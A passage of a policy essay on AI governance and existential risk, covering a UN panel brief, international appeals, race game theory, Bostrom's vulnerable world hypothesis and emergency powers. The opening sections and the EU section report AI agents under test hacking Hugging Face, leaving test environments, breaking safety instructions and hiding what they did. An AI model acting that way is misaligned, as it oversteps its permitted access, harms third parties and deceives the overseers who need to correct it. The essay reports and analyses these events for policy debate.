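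Five days later a UN scientific panel published its first brief, on a hack that summer by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf without step-by-step instructions. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports that agents OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between May and July. The General Assembly set up the panel of 40 independent experts in August 2025.

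Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) raised the graver concern that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty about one as evidence of safety.

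Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the panel treated a company's failure as a technical puzzle and neglected corporate liability. Both descriptions of the break-in can be true, because a company can be at fault for failing to contain an agent that had learned the wrong goal, but they suggest different remedies. Courts and regulators already know how to punish poor security. However, better security may only work for a while if agents learn to understand safeguards and plan around them, as the panel fears.

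On the day of the brief, Finland and Norway released a joint appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatures from 20 countries and the European Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's response to the week's events, credits the appeal to 22 countries. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China, where companies build the most capable models, did not sign, nor did Britain, France or India.

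The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to share reports of serious incidents and to help countries in every region gain the expertise to evaluate AI. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, help with verification and call states together when AI systems pass certain levels of capability.

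World leaders discussed AI at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI and a shared framework for managing its risks, with independent oversight. He said power over AI was "highly-concentrated" and growing faster than people could understand its consequences (Moyo, *UN chief warns about 'killer robots' amid AI debate*, 2026). Trump said the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He wanted to encourage the technology but promised to watch it closely. Emmanuel Macron wanted countries to be able to audit AI models for themselves, but he also said France would take part in the race to build them (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

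The next day Altman and Amodei briefed the Security Council, together with Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests were more specific than the 2023 statement, which two of the three had signed, but none would require a company to stop building more powerful systems. Aguirre wanted much more, including licences for AI companies, criminal liability for executives whose systems do significant harm, and a halt to the most dangerous lines of work.

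### Speeches, promises and laws

Most of what happened that month does not oblige anyone to act. The Secretary-General can urge governments to act and the panel can advise them, but neither can give orders. The appeal by Finland and Norway has no legal force either. Its signatories call for "mandatory" tests, which only a legislature can impose. Even if states created the institution the appeal describes, it would have much less power than the atomic energy authority that the United States proposed in 1946, which would have run the dangerous plants itself.

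Some governments and companies have since made voluntary commitments. On 9 November the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed a declaration in Paris with ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI were not among the ten. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will build a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, with attention to cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. They also promise to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format so that outsiders can compare models.

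The companies agreed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. The effect of that promise depends on the standards, and the American government, which has the most direct authority over Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, did not sign. It had refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 AI summit in Paris. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* (2026) reports that at the next summit, in India, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios rejected any global governance of AI.

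In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed a letter calling on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", meaning uses of AI that every country would ban (*Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN*, The Star, 2025). The appeal by Finland and Norway, made a year later, proposes no such ban.

The most far-reaching bill in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, 2026) objects that the definitions would cover systems people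 already use. Casar's priority for the next Congress is now a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Anthropic circulated a far milder bill. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent, which would be very hard to prove about an event without precedent. Sanders and Casar face the opposite problem of having to decide in advance which technical traits are too dangerous to allow.

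The European Union has gone furthest in binding law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required companies offering the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice that helps companies comply lists loss of control among the risks they should assess. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, as The Next Web (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The Commission can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale in Europe, and fine the company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

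The first big test may come soon. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, the Commission can act against a dangerous model once it is on the market, but not during testing, when the break-in at Hugging Face took place.

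China now discusses the danger more openly. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself very quickly, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay does not bind the Chinese government, but it casts doubt on the common American argument that caution is pointless because Beijing does not take the danger seriously.

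### How a warning can speed up a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes conditions under which rivals developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not slow down as they learned that it was more dangerous than they had thought. AGI could do any mental work that people do.

The model has two countries, and each must decide whether to deploy AGI before the other.

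1. AGI is worth *V*, and deploying it costs *I*.
2. It is safe with probability *π*. If it is safe, the country that comes second gets a share *S* of the value and the first gets the rest. Tan expects *S* to be close to zero, because the first country would dominate the second.
3. If it is not safe, each country suffers a loss *D*, whichever of them deployed it.

The country that goes first can therefore expect

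*L* = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*,

and the one that comes second can expect

*F* = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*.

Each country prefers to go first if *L* is greater than *F*. The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both formulas, so it cancels out, and the racing condition is

*V* > *I* ÷ [(1 − 2*S*)*π*].

But deployment is worth its risks to the country that does it only if *L* is greater than zero, which requires

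*V* > [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*] ÷ [(1 − *S*)*π*].

If *V* lies between these two thresholds, each country would rather deploy than let its rival do so, even though it expects to lose by deploying. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

Suppose AGI is worth $10 trillion to the first country to deploy it and nothing to the second, costs $1 trillion to deploy, and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. Suppose also that a disaster would cost each country $50 trillion. The first to deploy can expect to lose $3 trillion, and the other can expect to lose $10 trillion. Both would be better off if nobody deployed it, but if one of them is going to, each would rather be first. Doubling the damage to $100 trillion raises the expected losses to $13 trillion and $20 trillion, so going first is still better by $7 trillion.

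Tan concludes that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the race once it has begun. This depends on an assumption about what happens if a country holds back. The formula for *F* describes a world in which the rival has deployed its system. If the rival holds back too, neither country loses anything. Suppose a country thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival will deploy if it waits. With *S* at zero, waiting costs it *q*(1 − *π*)*D* on average, so going first is the better choice only if

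*q* > 1 − (*πV* − *I*) ÷ [(1 − *π*)*D*].

The table uses the same example with different amounts of damage.

| Damage to each country | Going first beats coming second if AGI is worth more than | Deployment is worth the risk if AGI is worth more than | Chance that the rival will deploy, above which a country should go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $3.75 trillion | Any |
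| $50 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $13.75 trillion | 30% |
| $100 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $26.25 trillion | 65% |
| $500 trillion | $1.25 trillion | $126.25 trillion | 93% |

The second column never changes, which is Tan's result. But the last column rises steeply, so a warning can slow a race if each side has some reason to believe that the other will wait. At $500 trillion, a country should hold back unless it is almost certain that its rival will go ahead. An earlier RAND study similarly found that restraint can be stable when the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that the RAND study describes the time before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way each side assumes that the other will continue. The outcome therefore depends on whether the two governments can check on each other.

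A warning is most likely to speed up the race if each side thinks its own safety work is better. Suppose a country believes that its system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. That gives it an extra reason to go first, worth a tenth of the damage, *D*. If *D* is $50 trillion, this is $5 trillion, enough to justify going first even if AGI has no value. The motive grows stronger as the feared disaster gets larger. Tan sees the same reasoning among the leaders of AI companies, including Amodei and Elon Musk, who have argued that responsible developers need to be at the front.

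Trump's answer on 10 September fits the racing condition but does not confirm the model. He said he was not worried about extinction, and for someone who thinks *D* is zero, the prize alone is enough reason to race. Tan also expects a small disaster to change little unless it leads governments to alter the rewards. There were many speeches after the break-in at Hugging Face, but the American position on international rules did not change. However, that incident was mild, and a deadly one might have had more effect.

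Tan proposes two ways of altering the rewards. The first is to require a developer to deposit a large sum, which it would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. To match the harm to both countries, the deposit would have to be twice *D*, or $100 trillion in the example, which is close to a year's output of the world economy. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this but thinks a smaller deposit would still help. The second is to promise the loser part of the prize. In the example, the second country would need about 48 per cent, and it is hard to see why a country that had just gained decisive power would keep such a promise. Inspections could calm the race while both sides are far from AGI, but they could set off a final rush if one side learned that the other was about to finish.

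### A shared danger as a contest with China

Critics of the AI race think American officials have helped create it by describing AI as a matter of national security, a pattern Sears also found with the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which argued that the United States "must win", is a clear example of this framing. It uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of its seven uses of "existential", three describe a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger from AI itself.

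Official language has moved in the same direction. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan compares the AI contest to the space race and calls winning it "imperative". Investors in Stargate, a private plan to build American data centres, promised between $100 billion and $500 billion. The original Manhattan Project cost about $30 billion in today's money, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*.

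Describing AI development as an arms race can weaken safety policy. Modern Diplomacy's *Trump Delays AI Executive Order Amid Fears US Could Lose Ground* (2026) reports that Trump delayed an executive order on AI in May 2026 amid fears that the United States could lose ground to China. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that the arms race story protects American companies, because they can present any call for accountability as a threat to the nation. Companies do have an obvious interest in that story, but it may still be true.

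Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, set out three dangers. The first is that the United States might start a race and lose it. The second is war. Because officials cannot count AI capabilities as they can missiles, two governments might each believe that they would win. A government might also strike first if it feared that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. Others think that countermeasures would defeat such an attack. The third danger is that developers in a hurry cut corners on safety and humanity loses control of AI altogether. Rendall and colleagues add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

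The evidence on China is mixed. The essay in *Qiushi* fits their view, but in October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which suggests that it regards AI as a strategic asset as well as a danger. American officials cannot be sure which of these concerns will guide Beijing if superintelligence becomes feasible.

Appeals to national security sometimes help AI safety rather than hinder it. A 2026 article in Lawfare, a website on law and security, described signs that the Trump administration wanted to learn more about new models before they caused harm. Officials had become worried about cyberattacks and were considering an order that would have AI companies share more information with the government's cybersecurity programmes. A president who rejects talk of extinction may still want to know whether a new model can break into a power grid, and some of the same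 tests would help assess both risks.

### The case for keeping a lead

Someone can take the risk of extinction seriously and still want the United States to stay ahead in AI, partly because a rival could do harm with a system that works as intended. The America First Policy Institute's *America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* predicts that AI will speed up the design of new biological weapons, and warns that the country is not prepared to keep such capabilities from its adversaries. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), supporters of a US lead also fear that a decisive Chinese advantage would end American military and economic power, and perhaps Western democracy. If one government used AI to rule the world permanently, that might itself be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition.

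An American pause would not remove this danger if China carried on, and Guterres made a similar point about isolated pauses. A lead can also give a country time to be cautious. A country a year ahead can spend six months making its system safer and still finish first, while one level with its rival risks falling behind whenever it stops. Tan's model supports this, because a country confident that its rival cannot deploy soon has no need to hurry. The leading country also has more to offer in a negotiation.

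A government can widen its lead in AI by speeding up its own companies or by slowing down a rival, for example by limiting sales of advanced chips. UnHerd (2025) observes that officials who worry more about AI itself tend to prefer the second approach, since winning the race doesn't help a country that loses control of the technology. Slowing a rival gives American developers more time without pushing them to rush. But it may also convince Chinese leaders that the United States means to dominate them, and so give them more reason to race.

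The argument is strong but incomplete, because a lead makes people safer only if the leading country uses some of the extra time for safety work. If Trump is right about the size of the lead, a month of independent testing before each major release would use up about a twelfth of it. According to an article in Lawfare, American superiority in AI brings some benefits, but they do not justify dropping the cost-benefit tests that regulators apply to every other technology. The case for a lead supports export controls and better protection against the theft of models, but not freeing American companies from safety rules, since that uses none of the lead for the caution that was supposed to make it worth having.

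### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a race to superintelligence and argue that governments should treat AI as they have treated electricity or the internet. By "normal" they mean that AI, though important, is a tool that people can keep under control, and that its effects will arrive over decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three processes: inventing new AI methods, turning them into useful products, and changing how people and organisations work. Methods can advance very fast while changes in how people work take a generation. Factories gained little from electricity for almost forty years after the first power stations opened, because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous,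 as in medicine, because regulators and customers will demand proof that it works.

They also distinguish intelligence from power, arguing that a clever system can do little harm if people limit its access, monitor it and can switch it off. They expect more human work to consist of supervising AI as it takes over more tasks. They put the main defences against misuse outside the model. Fraud is hard to detect when a model is helping to write an email, for example, but a bank or an email provider can often detect it.

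Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two approaches to policy, nonproliferation and resilience. Nonproliferation means restricting who may build or hold powerful AI, through licences or bans on publishing models. They think this would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few companies, so that one failure could affect everyone. Resilience means making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, for example through incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, stronger cybersecurity and public health, and more technical expertise in government. They reject estimates of the probability of extinction as a basis for policy, and none of these resilience measures depends on one.

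Progress since 2025 has challenged this view. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, the evaluator METR (2026) tracks how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that AI can complete half the time. That figure rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that they always expected capabilities to grow quickly, and that the wider economy has hardly sped up. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the low end of its range over the previous two years. AI may not have changed how most organisations work yet, just as electric motors did not change most factories at first.

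The break-in at Hugging Face is harder for them to explain. Slow adoption protects people when a system does harm only after hospitals, banks or armies start using it. OpenAI's agents did harm while the company was still testing them, so caution by customers and regulators could not help. If AI also begins to do most of the research that improves AI, developers could build new generations of models without waiting for anyone else to adopt the previous ones. It is unclear how close this is. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly even though AI wrote most of its code, but in November its chief called AI's help in building new models a major factor in recent gains.

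The incident also supports part of their case. The UN panel's immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, and limiting an agent's access is the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They would expect each such failure to lead to better precautions, as accidents did in aviation. Panel member Qinghua Lu also pointed to aviation and medicine as models, but doubted their methods would be enough for agents that are increasingly hard to monitor.

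Resilience and better precautions afterwards would not help against a catastrophe that nobody survives. People who think AI is quite likely to cause such a catastrophe will want to prevent it, if necessary by stopping some kinds of research. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk is too speculative to justify the losses from stopping that research.

Both camps want incident reporting and better security, which governments could require without deciding whether superintelligence is near. They disagree about measures such as Casar's ban on recursive self-improvement. A premature ban gives up useful research, but by the time a government has proof of the danger, the AI systems it wants to stop may already be beyond its control.

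## Emergency powers and who decides on humanity's behalf

When a government acts without proof that a technology could end civilisation, the size of the feared disaster can seem to justify almost any measure. Many people who would reject a camera in every home to prevent burglary might accept one to prevent everyone's death. New Humanist, a British magazine, warns that fear of AI could lead democracies to use emergency powers and suspend freedoms. Nick Bostrom has followed this reasoning to an extreme conclusion without endorsing it.

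### The urn of inventions

Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones do some harm. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot un-invent things, so they cannot put a ball back.

Nuclear weapons were a grey ball, because a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments might have banned nuclear physics, but the secret would have leaked or someone else would have discovered it. If only one person in a million were willing to destroy a city whatever happened to them, there would now be about 8,000 such people.

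The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means the present world, in which states cannot reliably stop every dangerous individual, nothing can reliably make states cooperate, and people have widely varying motives. He counts an event as devastation if it kills at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or more than halves world output for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today, so humanity could recover from some of the disasters that meet this definition.

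| Type | Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | What might contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful states have reasons to use a devastating weapon | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Global governance |
| 2b | Many people gain from small harmful acts that add up to a disaster | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
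| 0 | Careful people overlook a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody else rushes ahead |

Scientists have made serious mistakes about hidden dangers. They expected the 1954 American nuclear test Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons, but it released 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom thinks it lucky that they made this mistake rather than one in their earlier calculation of whether the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere.

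He considers two gentler ways to reduce such dangers. Stopping all technological progress would be unrealistic and, in his view, an existential catastrophe in itself, but he favours slowing particularly dangerous research and speeding up protective technology. Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilisation with a future invention. If the answer lies between one and 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the number of such people lowers the chance of disaster by at most log₁₀ 2 ÷ 4, or about 7.5 percentage points.

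### Policing everyone

Bostrom concludes that only very effective preventive policing and strong global governance could protect civilisation against most "black balls", technologies that by default destroy the civilisation that invents them. He illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send recordings to computers that look for suspicious behaviour. An official reviews each alarm and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that monitoring everyone would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. A single country that refused to take part could endanger all the others, so a global authority might have to compel it.

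Such a system would have to be extraordinarily accurate. If it wrongly flagged one harmless person in a thousand, it would flag eight million of them, a thousand for each of the 8,000 dangerous people. If it caught 99 per cent of the dangerous people, 80 would still get through. Civilisation could survive if each of those 80 could destroy one city, but perhaps not if each could release a plague that killed billions.

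Bostrom also argues that states might have to build the surveillance system before they need it. A blogger could turn a published laboratory result into instructions for mass destruction within days, while universal surveillance would take years to set up. States could keep the system on standby, but he admits this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government might switch it on for its own purposes. One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to approve its use.

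Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question and does not say whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance outweigh the dangers, so it would be unfair to read his paper as a plea for a police state. He warns that surveillance could help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority control private life, and that a world government committed to a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He would begin with modest steps such as background checks in some laboratories and better protection for whistleblowers.

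Even so, his summary for policymakers says that a general defence against the first type of vulnerability would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) fear that aspiring autocrats could use such recommendations to undermine democracy. They see little evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also point out that the states, armed forces and technology companies that would control the system themselves create many of the dangers.

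According to Bostrom, the case for these powers is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable, but he does not estimate that probability. Deciding whether to grant the powers would also require an estimate of the danger they pose. Suppose the chance of devastation this century is 5 per cent and universal surveillance would cut it to 1 per cent. If surveillance also raised the chance of an equally bad permanent world tyranny by more than four percentage points, it would do more harm than good. The tyranny might well be worse than the devastation, because humanity could recover from losing 15 per cent of its people, but a regime that watched everyone might last indefinitely.

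### Security in humanity's name

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, see the Vulnerable World Hypothesis as the most dramatic sign so far of where uncritical thinking about security can lead. Their main subject is Sears's proposal that security policy should protect humanity rather than only states. They credit him with making explicit what others in the field had left vague, but raise three objections.

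Hobson and Corry distrust the word "humanity" because it presents everyone as one endangered population and hides how unequally people cause and suffer the danger. American officials chose to run the Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, but the fallout poisoned people on islands downwind. Hobson and Corry add that people have committed terrible violence in the name of humanity and civilisation, often against those they regarded as savages.

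Critics also object to treating risks as threats. A threat is direct and close, like an army at the border, whereas a risk may only be a condition that makes harm possible later, such as a laboratory technique that someone could misuse. The emergency of an invasion can end when the army leaves, but there will always be something that could contribute to a future disaster, so a government that takes exceptional measures against mere possibilities has no obvious point at which to stop.

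Somebody has to decide what humanity needs, and Hobson and Corry fear that a "global security elite" would do so in the interests of powerful states while claiming to act for everyone. Bostrom's paper gives this fear some support. He notes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose a solution on the rest of the world in an emergency.

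Hobson and Corry warn of these dangers but do not try to measure them. Unequal exposure is a reason to give the people most at risk a say, but it does not show that they would be better off without protection. People in poor countries would also die in an engineered pandemic or a nuclear winter. The fear of endless emergency and rule by an elite is easier to check, because governments have declared hundreds of emergencies over more familiar dangers.

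### What governments do with emergency powers

Nine out of ten national constitutions allow for a state of emergency, which usually gives the government extra powers and reduces citizens' rights. In *The Effectiveness of Emergency Constitutions after Natural Disasters*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) examined whether these provisions help governments cope with disasters. They scored constitutions on whether a government in an emergency may dissolve parliament, suspend basic rights, seize property or censor the media. They found that the more of these powers a constitution offered, the more people died in natural disasters, even after adjusting for the number of people affected. In an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, the power to suspend rights accounted for most of the pattern.

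Bjørnskov and Voigt suspect that governments use emergency powers for their own benefit instead of saving lives. But the link between greater powers and more deaths was much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency. Something else about these countries, such as officials who face little scrutiny at any time, might explain both the powers and the deaths. Cremer and Kemp cite a finding of this kind as evidence that deaths rise with the number of emergency provisions a government uses, but Bjørnskov and Voigt measured the powers available, not their use. Their results do not prove that emergency powers cause deaths, and they do not support the idea that such powers save lives.

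During COVID-19, many governments faced the same danger at once, so their responses can be compared. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *This time is different?*, found that governments were more likely to declare one if doing so gave them more additional power under their constitutions. They conclude that the severity of the epidemic was irrelevant, but their own estimates show that countries with more reported infections were more likely to declare an emergency. Public health and the attraction of power both seem to have mattered.

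Some governments abused the situation. Serbia's government banned gatherings of more than 100 people and then argued that this prevented parliament from meeting, so parliament did not confirm the state of emergency as the constitution required. Police in several countries arrested journalists. Overall, though, governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to act against journalists than those that had not. The clearest difference was among autocracies, where 52 per cent of those whose constitutions offered extensive emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16 per cent of those whose constitutions offered few.

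Other scholars worried about governments that did too little, such as those of Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil and Donald Trump in the United States. More power for these governments would not necessarily have helped. *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that more democratic countries had fewer excess deaths, contrary to the view that autocracies handle such crises better because they can act quickly and without opposition. Democracies differ from autocracies in many other ways, so this does not prove that democracy itself saved lives.

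Lührmann and Rooney studied a longer record, covering 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016. *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019) found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency, and the revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), raised the figure to 75 per cent. If a democracy normally had a 4 per cent chance of starting to decline in a given year, a 75 per cent increase would raise it to 7 per cent, so most emergencies need not end in decline. Some countries also declare emergencies because their democracy is already in trouble. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse.

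The evidence from COVID-19 is similarly mixed. *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of the research, found studies in which the pandemic sped up an existing slide towards autocracy, as in Hungary and India, and others in which it did no lasting damage. South Africa imposed severe lockdowns, but *Public health and democratic governance* reports that the country's Freedom House rating for political rights and civil liberties was the same in 2021 as before the pandemic.

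More than 2,000 national and local governments have declared a climate emergency, but the declarations are usually statements of concern that bring no special powers. Britain's House of Commons declared an emergency in May 2019, and the next month Parliament committed the country by law to net-zero emissions by 2050. It is hard to credit the declaration for the law, because the government had already asked its advisers to review the target the previous autumn. Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency in June 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of an oil pipeline. In these cases, declaring an emergency neither led to repression nor guaranteed action.

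### Ordinary measures and existing power

Most proposals for reducing existential risk do not involve emergency powers. Shulman and Thornley's package consists mainly of pandemic defences, the American law on catastrophic risk mainly requires assessments and plans, and the EU regulates AI companies much as it regulates other industries. Even a pandemic does not necessarily require a constitutional emergency. Japan and Ireland both relied on ordinary laws to deal with COVID-19. Japan's constitution has no emergency provision, because of past abuses, and Ireland's covers only war and armed rebellion, according to the Westminster Foundation for Democracy.

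Governments can also watch a few important suppliers instead of the whole population. Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people would not need their own machines. This would be much less intrusive than a freedom tag, though it would give those companies considerable power over research.

In *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Sundaram (2023) argues that control from above is only one of many ways to make science safer. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Nobody had been harmed, but the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked scientists to put off some experiments until they had discussed the dangers, and as far as anyone knows, they did. At a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, scientists agreed to match laboratory precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment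 and to postpone the most dangerous work. Their recommendations became the basis for American regulation.

Asilomar shows that restraint does not always require policing, but it also raises the question of who decides. About 150 molecular biologists, a few lawyers and one bioethicist attended, and they left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. Some critics suspect that they wanted to avoid stricter rules from outside. Voluntary restraint also does not stop someone who wants to cause a disaster, the problem that led Bostrom to consider surveillance.

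If societies do nothing, a few people will still make decisions that could endanger everyone. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, an arrangement that the scholar Elaine Scarry calls a "thermonuclear monarchy". Richard Nixon once boasted that he could pick up the telephone and in 25 minutes 70 million people would be dead. A few company heads decide which advanced AI systems to build. New rules could take some of this power away from them. But the nuclear example also supports the critics, because the United States gave its president this power in response to a threat to national survival.

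Another reply is that governments can limit themselves to policies that citizens would accept, as Shulman and Thornley propose. That would rule out the Panopticon today, but what people accept can change quickly. Forty-five days after the attacks of September 2001, the United States adopted the Patriot Act, which allowed the government to detain migrants indefinitely without prosecuting them. Bostrom expects that if terrorists destroyed several great cities, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Public consent is therefore a better safeguard if citizens set the limits before a disaster and make them hard to remove afterwards.

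### Limits that might hold

Requiring a legislature to approve an emergency seems to restrain governments in normal times. Research by Bjørnskov and Voigt, summarised in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2024), found that governments declare emergencies more readily when the rules make it easy. In the spring of 2020, however, stricter rules made no measurable difference. Governments also sometimes break the rules. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* examined 853 declarations and found that 115, or about 13 per cent, were unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often.

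Declarations were also more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This may simply be because each extra requirement is another rule a government can break. The Serbian case suggests a better design, in which an emergency ends automatically after a few days unless parliament meets and votes to continue it. This would give the government a reason to let parliament meet.

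Strict rules on emergencies can also push governments towards powers that don't require declaring one. Among democracies whose leaders had weak powers to rule by decree, 79 per cent declared an emergency during the first wave of COVID-19. Among those with strong decree powers, the share was 41 to 60 per cent, depending on how much extra power an emergency offered. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring an emergency, and India imposed a national lockdown without involving parliament. The Israel Democracy Institute describes the wider use of such orders in India as undeclared rule by decree. Limits on formal emergencies will achieve little unless they also cover decrees.

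Bjørnskov and Voigt recommend a fixed time limit for every emergency. They also want any law passed during an emergency to lapse when it ends, unless parliament passes it again through the normal process. How well a time limit works depends largely on who can extend it. In the United States, a national emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 for more than forty years. In France, parliament controlled the renewals after the Paris attacks of November 2015, but it extended the emergency six times. It then moved several of the powers into ordinary law, so they outlasted the emergency.

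Courts can review emergency measures afterwards, though Bjørnskov and Voigt concede that the record is mixed. Some governments closed the courts during the pandemic, so people could not challenge the new rules. Research covered in *COVID-19 and democracy* found that countries with a stronger rule of law and more democratic elections before the pandemic were less likely to see their democracy decline. Safeguards seem to work best where governments already obeyed them, and less well in the countries that need them most.

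In citizens' assemblies, people chosen by lot hear evidence and debate for weeks or months. Assemblies are too slow to manage an emergency but could help decide in advance which measures would be acceptable. Cremer and Kemp want them to consider proposals for reducing existential risk, and a wider group of citizens to approve those proposals. They argue that ordinary people would probably not sacrifice huge numbers of living people for a tiny improvement in the prospects of a distant future. Assemblies do sometimes support demanding policies, and some have recommended sweeping changes to limit climate change, including laws against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of nature.

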